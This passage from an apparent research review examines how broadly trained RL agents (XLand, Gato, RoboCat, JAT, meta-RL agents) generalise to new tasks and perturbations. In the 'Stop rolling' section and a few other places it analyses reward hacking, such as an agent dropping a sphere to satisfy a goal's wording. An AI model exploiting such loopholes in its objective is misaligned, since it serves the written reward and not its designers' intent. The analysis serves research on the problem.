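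General training also helped agents learn puzzles that direct training could not, though Matthews and colleagues saw this on only two of the 74 puzzles. In one, a car must first back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this puzzle never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded in about 5 percent of its attempts before practicing this puzzle, which was enough for further training to make it reliable. On one other puzzle, however, the general agent learned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

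### A thousand robot bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) is the most direct comparison of variety and quantity in robotics. It generated 1,012 simulated humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, and held out 20 percent for testing. It used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each body, then trained one policy to imitate the experts, so only the experts learned from reward.

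As the policy trained on more bodies, its average reward on unseen ones rose from 18 to nearly 30. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies of each type for four-legged and six-legged robots, but continued for humanoids. A policy trained on only 5 percent of the bodies, about 40 robots, improved little after its training data had quadrupled. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) also found that scores on unseen robots rose as the number of training robots grew from 25 to 100, though the rate depended on the learning method.

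Most of these tests use bodies from the same generator. On a mixture of all three body types, the policy trained on every type earned two to five times as much reward as policies trained on only one. It also worked on two real robots without further training, although the training set had included robots with a similar structure. With the movement of one rear knee restricted, the four-legged robot adopted a stable limp. This is encouraging evidence on perturbation fragility, but the generator had varied joint limits too.

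*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) shows more directly that the kind of variety matters. It compared training on eight scenes containing the same object with training on eight objects in one scene each. Training on varied scenes did 6.6 percentage points better in new scenes, while training on varied objects did 9.4 points better with new objects.

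### Where the experiments disagree

The results from the Procgen recordings and the robot bodies both support adding varied tasks rather than more data on the same ones, and those from *Kinetix* support choosing the tasks well. The evidence on network size is less consistent. In CoinRun, the deeper network needed fewer levels than the small one, but in the regression experiment, the larger transformer needed about eight times as many tasks as one with half as many layers and half the width. Widening the larger model further made no difference.

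A possible explanation is that the small CoinRun network was too limited to play well. It solved only about 91 percent of levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels, so a more capable network had room to improve. The small transformer could already approach the general solution, and extra capacity may mainly have made it easier to memorise the pool of training tasks. The CoinRun results with 100 training levels fit this explanation, since both networks had almost perfect training scores and the deeper one did no better on new levels.

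Several recent studies of network size measure only performance on trained tasks, so they don't settle whether a larger network can stand in for more training tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues enlarged a plain network until it had as many parameters as more elaborate multi-task designs, and it outperformed them. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part that estimates future reward. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026), performance improved from 32 million to 308 million parameters, then levelled off at 736 million. But the largest model also trained with smaller batches because of memory limits, so its size may not explain the plateau.

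Results also differ on whether adding tasks helps agents with the tasks they train on. In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025), which used recorded data, average scores fell sharply between 10 and 80 tasks and then levelled off. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), simulated humanoids' average scores rose as the number of tasks went from one to nine, with the same total amount of practice. The humanoids collected their own experience, and their tasks, such as walking and running, had more in common than those in the 2025 paper.

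Variety can also hurt an agent that has to keep learning. McLean and colleagues found that training on more tasks at once helped networks stay able to learn. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) instead gave agents one set of tasks after another. A little variety helped them learn later sets, but a lot made later sets harder to learn.

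## Do agents trained across the XLand task space hold up on new tasks?

DeepMind's XLand agents, trained with reinforcement learning on millions of generated tasks, earned some reward on every generated test task that people could solve. They also coped with a few hand-built situations that the generator could not have produced. This is good evidence that broadly trained agents can handle new layouts, goals and opponents. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle the small changes that broke the Atari agents, because the controls, the physics and the language used to state goals were the same in training and in every test. The results also provide very little evidence about whether such agents would exploit loopholes.

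### A world, a game and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a simulated 3D space in which a program generates the tasks. Each task combines a world, a game and a set of other players.

The world is the initial state of play. It has floors at up to six heights, ramps between them, movable objects and up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point. Even a small world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

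The game gives each player a goal, built from statements that are either true or false at any moment. There are 212 of these statements, called predicates, and they use only four relations: near, on, see and hold. Being "near" something means being within a metre of it. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. One goal might be:

[hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow sphere)] ∨ [near(me, yellow sphere) ∧ see(me, opponent) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

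The player can hold the purple sphere while standing near the yellow one. Alternatively, it can stand near the yellow sphere with an opponent in view who isn't holding that sphere. If φᵢⱼ is predicate j of option i, the reward in state s is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

A player's reward at each step is 1 if every predicate in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. An episode has 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so no player can score more than 900. Familiar games such as hide and seek fit this format, with one player's goal being see(me, opponent) and the other's ¬see(opponent, me).

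The agent receives a small first-person image, readings about its own movement and anything it is holding, and its own goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. The best behaviour can depend on what the other players do. If the goal is to hold either of two spheres and a rival takes one, the agent should go for the other.

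### Choosing what to practise

The agents started from random behaviour and had no human play to copy. Their networks were modest, with a two-layer recurrent memory of 256 units per layer, so XLand tests broad training more than size.

An agent just starting to train would have learned nothing from most randomly generated tasks, so before training an agent on a task, the system ran that agent on it ten times and a policy that acts at random ten times. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored highly, the agent usually beat the random policy by some margin, and the random policy did badly. The thresholds were adjustable and could, for example, be set to reject any task on which the random policy averaged 5 points or more out of 900, or on which the agent ever scored above 450.

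The best thresholds change as an agent improves, so the system trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. It regularly compared their scores on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent did at least as well as another on both its weaker and its typical tasks, and clearly better overall, the system replaced the worse agent with a copy of the better one and randomly changed some of the copy's settings. An agent that excelled at a few games but failed at the rest could not win a comparison.

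Stooke and colleagues repeated this process for five generations. At the start of each new generation, the agents learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one, matching its action probabilities. That agent had itself learned from reward, and it also joined the pool of opponents and partners.

The first two generations trained on a substitute reward, which they received every time the goal changed from unmet to met or back again. An agent that can't see its reward has a reason not to move objects, since that might undo a success it hasn't noticed. Rewarding every change encouraged the agents to experiment. But they could also collect this reward repeatedly, like the targets in the boat race, and they learned to reach their goals without staying there. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the real reward.

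The choice of tasks mattered more than any other part of the system tested at this stage. In a setup similar to the third generation, removing the task filter lowered the score on the agents' weaker games by about 65 percent. Replacing population training with eight separate agents lowered it by about 20 percent, and also replacing the part of the network that handles goals lowered it by roughly another 30 percent. As with the physics puzzles in *Kinetix*, the agents needed well-chosen tasks as well as a huge supply of them.

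None of these experiments trained agents on a smaller or narrower set of XLand tasks and then gave them the same tests, so we can't tell how much of the final agent's success came from the breadth of its training.

### How much is "some reward"?

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by playing each of 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with each of seven different co-players. The generator rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the objects had different colours, and any training world that matched a test world. The test tasks were therefore held out from training, but they came from much the same generator as the training tasks.

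The final agent earned some reward on 95 percent of the new tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining tasks and concluded that no human could have solved them either. Nearly all required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. Excluding these tasks brings the figure to 100 percent.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent passes a task if it is rewarded on a single step. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so an agent that reached the right position by accident and left immediately would pass. The second generation, trained on the substitute reward, had already passed 91 percent of the test tasks while scoring poorly on many of them.

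A second measure is the agent's score in each game divided by a reference score, which is the best result that a mixture of already trained agents can achieve. The final agent reached at least 82 percent of the reference score in nine games out of ten, and at least 112 percent in half of them. After the second generation, the corresponding figures were 23 and 79 percent.

The 10th percentile is more informative than an average, and the calculation uses the least favourable mixture of co-players for each goal. However, it averages over worlds, so an agent could fail in one type of landscape and still get a respectable score for the game. The reference agents are a bigger limitation, because some had trained only on simpler versions of XLand and two did nothing or acted at random. A score of 112 percent therefore shows that the agent beat this group, but not how close it came to the best possible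 play or to human play.

The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points out of a maximum of 900 on these tasks, which is at least 65 percent of what a perfect player would score. It earned some reward on 36 of the 42, though one of those only required it to stay where it started.

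Further training nearly doubled the agent's average score on a selection of the hand-designed tasks, from 39 to 77 percent of the 900-point maximum. The agent trained on each task for 100 million steps, or about half an hour. Agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9 percent and in most cases never earned anything. This shows that the general agent had learned skills it could build on, but not that its training was more efficient overall, since it had already practised for about 2,000 times as long. The higher scores are also not evidence that the original agent was robust, because the extra training changed its weights.

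### A world without ramps

The generated test tasks resemble the training tasks, so a few hand-built situations are a better test of how the agent handles change. In one, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led there. The generator always connected its floors, so the agent had never faced this problem.

The agent moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a way up, and then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, and its internal estimate of future reward rose sharply. It then walked up the slab to the pyramid.

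Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or may just move things around when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several other ways, and cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental although it happens consistently. Even if the agent didn't plan a ramp, the behaviour counts in its favour, because trying things and recognising a useful result is a good strategy in unfamiliar surroundings.

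The agent did something similar with three cubes in an open room. It had to place the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube had to go in the middle. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute, looked at the result several times, and stopped when the arrangement was right. Ghosh and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence-gathering. However, during training the network also had to predict which predicates in its goal were true, which directly taught it to recognise success.

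In another test, the researchers switched the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the switch. The researchers think this may be because the network processes the goal separately from its memory of the episode. Broad training may therefore have contributed little to this result.

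The agent also handled unfamiliar opponents. Thirteen snapshots from different points in the final agent's training played hide and seek against one another in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, although they had never trained on that game or against those opponents. But none of the snapshots had trained specifically to find another's weaknesses, so these matches were an easier test than facing an opponent that had.

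The agent failed when a chasm separated it from its target, because it fell in and could not get out. In every training world, a player that dropped off a ledge could find its way back, so training had never penalised the agent for being careless about falling. More worlds from the same generator would not have exposed the problem, as with the lazy opponent in *Pong*. The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row.

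The agent also failed when it had to lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was programmed to follow it. The agent could have discovered this by moving around and watching the other player, but it experimented only with objects. After half an hour of training on this task, it learned to lead the other player reliably.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanatory post by the blogger 1a3orn, argues that slightly more varied training worlds, including some that require building ramps, would easily fix the climbing failures. That seems likely, but the designers would have to think of each kind of change before the agent meets it, and they can't count on doing that outside a simulator.

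### What stayed the same in every task

*Building agents that know how to experiment* (Shah, 2021), a newsletter by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, suggests as a rough first approximation that such agents will cope with changes in a feature if it varied during training, and won't otherwise. Shah worked at DeepMind but was writing independently. Sorting XLand's features by this rule shows that its tests left out a lot.

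| Part of the task | What varied in training | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | Layout, size and lighting | A small set of building blocks, and no inescapable pits |
| Objects | Position and size | Similar physics, four shapes and three colours |
| Players | Skill and goals | Controls, movement and the working of the gadgets |
| Goals | Combinations of predicates | Four relations and one logical format |

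The changes that defeated the Atari agents fall on both sides of this division. The opponent that freezes in *Pong* closely resembles one of the original XLand co-players, which never moved. Objects in XLand also started in different places from one world to the next. The XLand agents would probably handle similar changes well, but only because they had practised them.

One simple test in XLand would be to recolour an object, such as by introducing a green cube when every cube in training was black, purple or yellow. Others would be to weaken gravity, shorten the freeze gadget's effect to one second, or make each turn command rotate the player a little further. A person would adjust to any of these changes quickly. Stooke and colleagues report no such experiments, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this kind of perturbation fragility. The world without ramps doesn't test for it,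 because removing the ramps made the task much harder. An agent may get past a hard new obstacle and still do badly after an easy change like the stopped cars in *Freeway*.

The agent's network receives its goal as a grid of numerical codes, although DeepMind describes the agent as reading a text description. XLand therefore can't test whether an agent copes with different wording. The 1a3orn post also points out that the "or" between options is built into the network, which makes the agent's ability to switch between options less impressive. A goal such as "(A or B) and (C or D)" has to be expanded into four separate options before the agent can receive it, and the test games never had more than three options.

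Shah predicted that the agents would fail at goals that the predicates cannot express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other. But three "near" predicates are enough to express that goal, because the test worlds contained one pyramid of each colour. A better example is a goal that depends on order, such as visiting the cube and then the sphere. No combination of predicates can express it, because each predicate describes only the present moment.

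Shah also predicted that the agents would not work outside XLand, and rejected the idea that they had learned general strategies for solving problems. The published tests are consistent with this view but don't settle it, because they all took place inside XLand. Later task spaces vary some of what XLand kept fixed. DeepMind's XLand 2.0, built for its AdA agent, adds changing rules for how objects interact, as does XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified grid version used in *ARM-FM* (2025).

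### Dropping the sphere to collect reward

One of the hand-designed tasks, "Stop rolling", looks at first like evidence that better agents exploit fewer loopholes. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope with a red floor at the bottom. The agent earns a point for each step on which the following is true:

¬on(purple sphere, red floor) ∧ ¬hold(me, purple sphere)

The task is meant to make the agent stop the sphere from rolling to the bottom of the slope. The best agent of the fourth generation instead repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it. It scored briefly during each fall because the sphere was not being held or touching the floor. The best agent of the fifth generation threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down with its body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall, then stood still and scored for the rest of the episode.

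Stooke and colleagues present this as one of several examples of improving behaviour and don't discuss it as reward hacking. This report interprets it as loophole exploitation because the fourth-generation agent satisfied the wording of the goal in a way its designers presumably hadn't intended. The fifth-generation agent did what they wanted.

But the dropping trick also scored poorly. Suppose each lift and drop takes three seconds and the sphere is in the air for half a second. The agent then earns a sixth of the available reward, or 150 points. An agent that traps the sphere after ten seconds and keeps it there earns about 825. Any agent that got better at maximising the written reward would switch from dropping to blocking, whether or not it tended to avoid loopholes. The observed reward and the designers' intention happened to favour the same behaviour, unlike in the boat race.

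The fourth-generation agent may not have learned to exploit anything. It had never trained on this task and couldn't see the task's reward, so training had not reinforced the trick in this setting. It may have been too clumsy to trap the sphere.

To find out whether exploitation fades, researchers would need a task in which the trick earns more reward than the intended solution. For example, they could give the agent a large bonus each time the sphere left its grip and separately record how long the sphere stayed off the red floor. If later generations still blocked the sphere, that would be evidence that exploitation fades, whereas dropping it faster would mean that greater skill had made the exploitation worse.

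XLand's millions of generated tasks can't show whether agents exploit differences between a stated reward and the intended goal, because a program assembled the goals at random and nobody intended anything beyond the formula. Loopholes could still come from the physics simulator. A commenter on the 1a3orn post who had worked on smaller reinforcement learning environments expected agents to exploit simulators heavily as developers made their worlds more realistic. The one physics bug that Stooke and colleagues describe made a task impossible and gave the agent nothing to exploit.

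## How far do Gato-style generalists transfer beyond their training tasks?

Gato-style agents usually need further training before they can do a task that was not in their training data. Pretraining on many tasks often reduces how much they need, though in some tests it did not help. Researchers have rarely tested these agents on small changes to tasks they already know, so there is little direct evidence of how well they handle such changes. The agents also learn by copying recorded behaviour, much of it from agents trained by reinforcement learning on a single task. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effects of broad training and model size than about reinforcement learning.

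### One stream of tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato is a transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence, as language models do, so its developers had to turn every kind of data into one sequence of tokens.

Text becomes a series of word pieces, each with a number from 0 to 31,999, and a button press becomes an integer below 1,024. The developers compressed continuous quantities, such as the torque at a robot's joint, into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into vectors. Each step of play consists of the observation, a separator and the action.

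Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₗ m(l) log p_θ(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is token l, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to predict what the recorded agent did next, but not what it saw next. Reward doesn't appear in this expression. If the recorded agent moved left, training makes "left" more likely in that situation, whether or not the move earned anything.

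Gato's training data covered 604 tasks, 596 of them control tasks. Most of the control recordings came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues used reward to filter the recordings, keeping only episodes that earned at least 80 percent of the specialist's best sustained return. Episodes that scored well by exploiting a loophole would also pass this filter, and an agent trained to imitate them could learn the loophole.

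Many tasks look alike, so Gato normally starts with part of a successful demonstration as a prompt to identify the task. But its context window holds only 1,024 tokens, and a single image can take up more than a hundred of them, so in some environments the window covers just a few moments of play.

### Scores on the training tasks

Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. Reed and colleagues also compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored clearly higher after training on the same amount of data. This comparison covers only tasks seen in training, so it doesn't show whether size helps with new ones.

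Gato's broad training also came with weaker performance on Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51. In the other seven games, the agents that supplied the training recordings were below human level. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training samples, so it may also have needed more Atari data.

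*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduces JAT, an open model about a sixth of Gato's size that also learned by imitation, and tests it only on its training tasks. JAT reached 99 percent of the expert score in BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, but only 14 percent on Atari. It learned nothing on some tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The Meta-World tasks share the same observation and action formats, and JAT received no demonstration as a prompt, so it may not have been able to tell which task to do.

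LDM-v0, the model in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, extended this approach to about 3,000 environments. Despite the title's mention of reinforcement learning, the model learned by predicting the actions of separately trained agents. It matched those agents in about 1,000 environments and reached 80 percent of their performance in more than 1,600. This breadth is impressive, but the agents set a fairly low standard because each had practised for only three million steps. The paper tested LDM-v0 mainly on its training environments, so it remains unclear whether the model learned strategies that transfer or mostly habits specific to each environment.

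### New tasks after further training

Ideally, Gato would learn a new task just from a demonstration in its prompt, but in early tests on new environments, a demonstration made no significant difference. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gato, updating the network's weights by training it further on a limited number of demonstrations of one task.

"A Generalist Agent" left four tasks out of pretraining, then trained four versions of the 364-million-parameter Gato network on each. One version had been pretrained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same domain, one only on text and images, and one not at all.

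Pretraining on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole, and it gave worse results than training from scratch on the assembly task. In a 3D apple-collecting task, pretraining on data from the same domain was enough to approach the maximum score, and pretraining on text and images also helped.

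In Atari *Boxing*, the network trained from scratch did better than every pretrained version. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the other data. But one pretrained version had trained only on other Atari games, so unrelated data such as captions and robot recordings can't be the whole explanation. Atari games also differ in controls and strategy.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, had more success with transfer between Atari games. Their recordings covered the whole training of DQN agents, including the early, clumsy play. The transformer learned to predict both the next action and the return still to come. During play, it samples a return R with probability proportional to

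p_θ(R | history) × exp[10(R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)]

and then picks an action that fits that return. The exponential factor is about 22,000 times larger at the top of the range than at the bottom, so the model favours high returns that it still considers plausible. It can therefore learn from bad play without copying it, although training is still supervised prediction.

The model averaged 126 percent of human performance across 41 games, but agents trained on a single game still did better. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it separately on five new games, including *Pong*, using a million recorded steps from each. It outperformed the other pretrained models, and larger versions learned the new games better. However, the agent trained from scratch for comparison used a different algorithm, CQL, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap between them. A pretrained version of CQL also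 beat the one trained from scratch, which is better evidence that pretraining helped. Larger CQL models did much worse on the new games, so the benefit of size depended on the training method. Lee and colleagues left open whether their model could play a new game without fine-tuning.

JAT did badly when other researchers tested it on new tasks. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) tested it on five held-out Meta-World tasks and five held-out Atari games. JAT failed on most of them, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations and when it had pretrained on five to ten times as much data. A simple lookup rule did better than JAT. At each step, it found the most similar situation in the new task's demonstrations and copied the recorded action. Sridhar and colleagues' own agent improved on this rule by combining it with a transformer, but without the lookup it did no better than random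 in new environments. JAT was weak even on the Atari games it had trained on, though, so a stronger generalist might do better on new tasks.

More varied recordings don't guarantee large gains either. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos had an on-screen display of the player's button presses, which they hid during training so that the model couldn't read off the answer. They then held out one game at a time, fine-tuned the model on it, and compared the result with an identical model trained from scratch. Pretraining raised task completion by an average of 10 percent in one game and 25 percent in another, in relative terms. In the second game, with 30 hours of data, the gain was 52 percent for combat but only 5 percent for tasks that relied on mechanics specific to that game.

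The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning would transfer better than imitation. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an agent whose success rate after reinforcement learning rose from 34 to 80 percent on one held-out side quest and from 48 to 84 percent on another, though these were new tasks in a familiar game. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* trained robot policies on up to 64 loosely related simulated tasks and found no generalisation to unseen ones, which often needed different movements. Directly adapting the policy even caused it to lose some of its existing ability on the held-out tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used further training, through live practice, to test its agents on held-out environments.

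### Stacking blue on green

Gato's robot experiments come closest to testing small changes. The robot had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. Reed and colleagues tested Gato, without fine-tuning, on five sets of block shapes that were missing from its training data. Gato did about as well as a network trained only on stacking, with success rates of 24.5 percent against 23 percent on one set and 66.5 percent against 66 percent on another. The stacking data already contained many other shapes, so the variety within that one task may have mattered more than Gato's hundreds of other tasks.

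"A Generalist Agent" then tested Gato on stacking a blue object on a green one. Every robot recording in Gato's pretraining showed red on blue. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations, supplemented with simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Pretraining made the new task much easier to learn, but a person who could already stack red on blue wouldn't need hundreds of demonstrations to stack blue on green.

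In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) measured success both before and after fine-tuning. RoboCat uses Gato's design and also learns by imitation, but it trains only on robot tasks. It receives a picture of the finished task as its goal. A version trained on a limited set of building tasks never succeeded at stacking blue on green with the real robot before fine-tuning. It succeeded 82 percent of the time after fine-tuning on 100 human demonstrations, and 88 percent after 500. In simulation, it could stack the same colours without fine-tuning with one type of robot arm but not with another.

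Broader robot training did help, as the full RoboCat, trained on 240 task variations, outperformed a limited version on the tasks that version was trained on. The full RoboCat also learned to lift a gear with an unfamiliar three-fingered hand, succeeding 86 percent of the time after 1,000 demonstrations. But after 1,000 demonstrations of fitting shaped blocks into matching holes, it succeeded only 13 percent of the time. Bousmalis and colleagues worked in labs with similar backgrounds, and they hope future agents will be robust to new textures.

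### Learning a change and withstanding it

The table separates success on new tasks from success after a small change to a familiar one.

| Agent | New tasks without further training | New tasks after further training | Small changes to a known task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | No significant gain from a demonstration in the prompt | Pretraining helped on three of four tasks | New block shapes |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Left open | Learned five Atari games | None reported |
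| RoboCat | Some simulated tasks | Learned most of the robot tasks tried | New block shapes and swapped colours |
| JAT | Failed on most | Still failed on most | None reported |
| NitroGen | Held-out games tested only after fine-tuning | Modest average gains on two games | None reported |
| LDM-v0 | Left open | Left open | None reported |

Sridhar and colleagues added one mild disturbance to their test games, which sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This never happened in the demonstrations. But the games or levels were also new to the agents, so the scores don't isolate the disturbance's effect.

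As with the XLand agents' extra training, success after fine-tuning isn't evidence that the original agent was robust. In the real-world colour swap, RoboCat never succeeded before fine-tuning but usually did after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations. Fast learning is valuable if someone notices the change and can collect demonstrations before a failure does harm, but it doesn't protect an agent that meets the change without warning. Fine-tuning can also make the agent worse at its original tasks, as Bousmalis and colleagues point out.

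JAT would be a good candidate for a direct test because its weights are public and it was trained on Atari games. Researchers could run it on *HackAtari*'s easier variations, such as *Freeway* with stopped cars, and check whether its scores drop less than those of the single-game agents it learned from. There is no strong reason to expect it to do better than those agents in *Pong*, because it learned from recordings of ordinary matches, where the opponent's paddle is just as useful a shortcut.

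## How does an agent learn to adapt within its own memory?

An agent can learn to adapt if it trains on many tasks, gets several attempts at each, and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. After training, its weights stay fixed, but what it remembers about the current task changes how it acts. Unlike Gato or RoboCat, it doesn't need anyone to collect demonstrations and retrain it when it meets something new. DeepMind's AdA, a large agent trained this way, improved with practice on more than 80 percent of new tasks from the generator that produced its training tasks. But the training tasks determine which possibilities such an agent considers, so it can fail to adapt when the right solution was rare or absent in training.

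### Slow learning that produces fast learning

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described this form of meta-reinforcement learning in the same month. Both used a recurrent network, whose memory is a set of numbers that it carries from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives its previous action, the reward that action earned, and any new observation.

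Training starts by drawing a task m at random from a distribution p(m), such as a newly generated maze. The agent then gets k trials, or attempts, at that task. The maze resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not. After the last trial, the training program wipes the memory and draws another task. (Duan and colleagues call the whole series a trial, but later work uses the word for a single attempt.) Training maximises

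J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with m ∼ p(m) and aₜ ∼ π_θ(a | hₜ)

θ stands for the network's weights, and the sum runs over every step of all k trials. The history hₜ contains all the agent's observations, actions and rewards since it started the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each trial separately, so knowing the exit's location has no value once the trial ends. Under this objective, an agent that explores in its first trial can get more reward in later ones.

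A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, θ, over many tasks. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning, and the changes in the network's memory as a fast form of adaptation. At test time, researchers freeze the weights, so the agent can adapt only through changes in its memory.

In Duan and colleagues' maze experiment, the agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target in a new maze and 39 on its second trial in the same maze. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

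They also tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the agent won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent won 438.9 times and the Gittins index won 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when it was trained to copy that method's choices. The network could therefore play that well, but slow reinforcement learning had not found the best weights.

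Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to give up immediate reward to get information. They gave it five pulls in a problem with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the first ten arms in turn until one gives 5, then staying with it, would average only 11.

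### The training tasks become the agent's assumptions

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain what an ideally trained network of this kind computes. The simplest case is prediction. The network is never told which task it faces, so it does best on average by considering every training task that could have produced the observations so far. Its prediction for the next observation x is

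P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₘ P(m | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P(m | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(m) P(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ | m)

This is Bayes' rule, where the prior p(m) is how often each task occurs in training. Training for accurate predictions pushes the network towards this rule because no other method predicts better on average. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a small pool of regression tasks weighted those tasks in the same way.

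Suppose a network has trained on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four tosses, it should predict another head with a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67 percent. If every training coin had instead landed heads either 10 or 90 percent of the time, the prediction after the same tosses should be 89 percent. Given a fair coin, this second network would swing between predicting mostly heads and mostly tails, however many tosses it was given, because its prior for a fair coin is zero and no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

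The best policy for an agent that acts also accounts for what each action would reveal. When the task is hidden, the agent faces the kind of partially observable problem that Ghosh and colleagues described.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this account on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems for which the researchers could calculate the optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. The researchers could also translate the contents of a network's memory into the statistics that a Bayesian agent would keep, such as the number of heads and tails. Translating those statistics back into the network's memory worked less well, probably because the networks also remembered irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses.

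These problems were tiny, lasting 20 steps each. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks, training may not reach the optimal policy, or the network may be unable to represent it. The theory also gives little basis for predicting how an agent will respond to observations that never occurred in training, because that depends on how the network generalises.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how the prior can mislead an agent. They trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so trying one arm revealed the value of the other. These agents did very well on such pairs, but on independent arms they did worse than agents trained on independent arms, as the Bayesian account predicts. If an agent trained on the linked pairs finds that one arm pays out 60 percent of the time, it will assume that the other pays out 40 percent, and may never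 discover that the other actually pays out 90 percent.

An ideal Bayesian agent also isn't extra cautious in unfamiliar situations, where it acts "as if the uncertainty were known" (*Beyond Bayes-optimality*, 2022). The paper changes the training procedure so that agents respond to gaps in their own knowledge, and shows that this works in simple decision-making experiments.

### Learning to adapt from recordings

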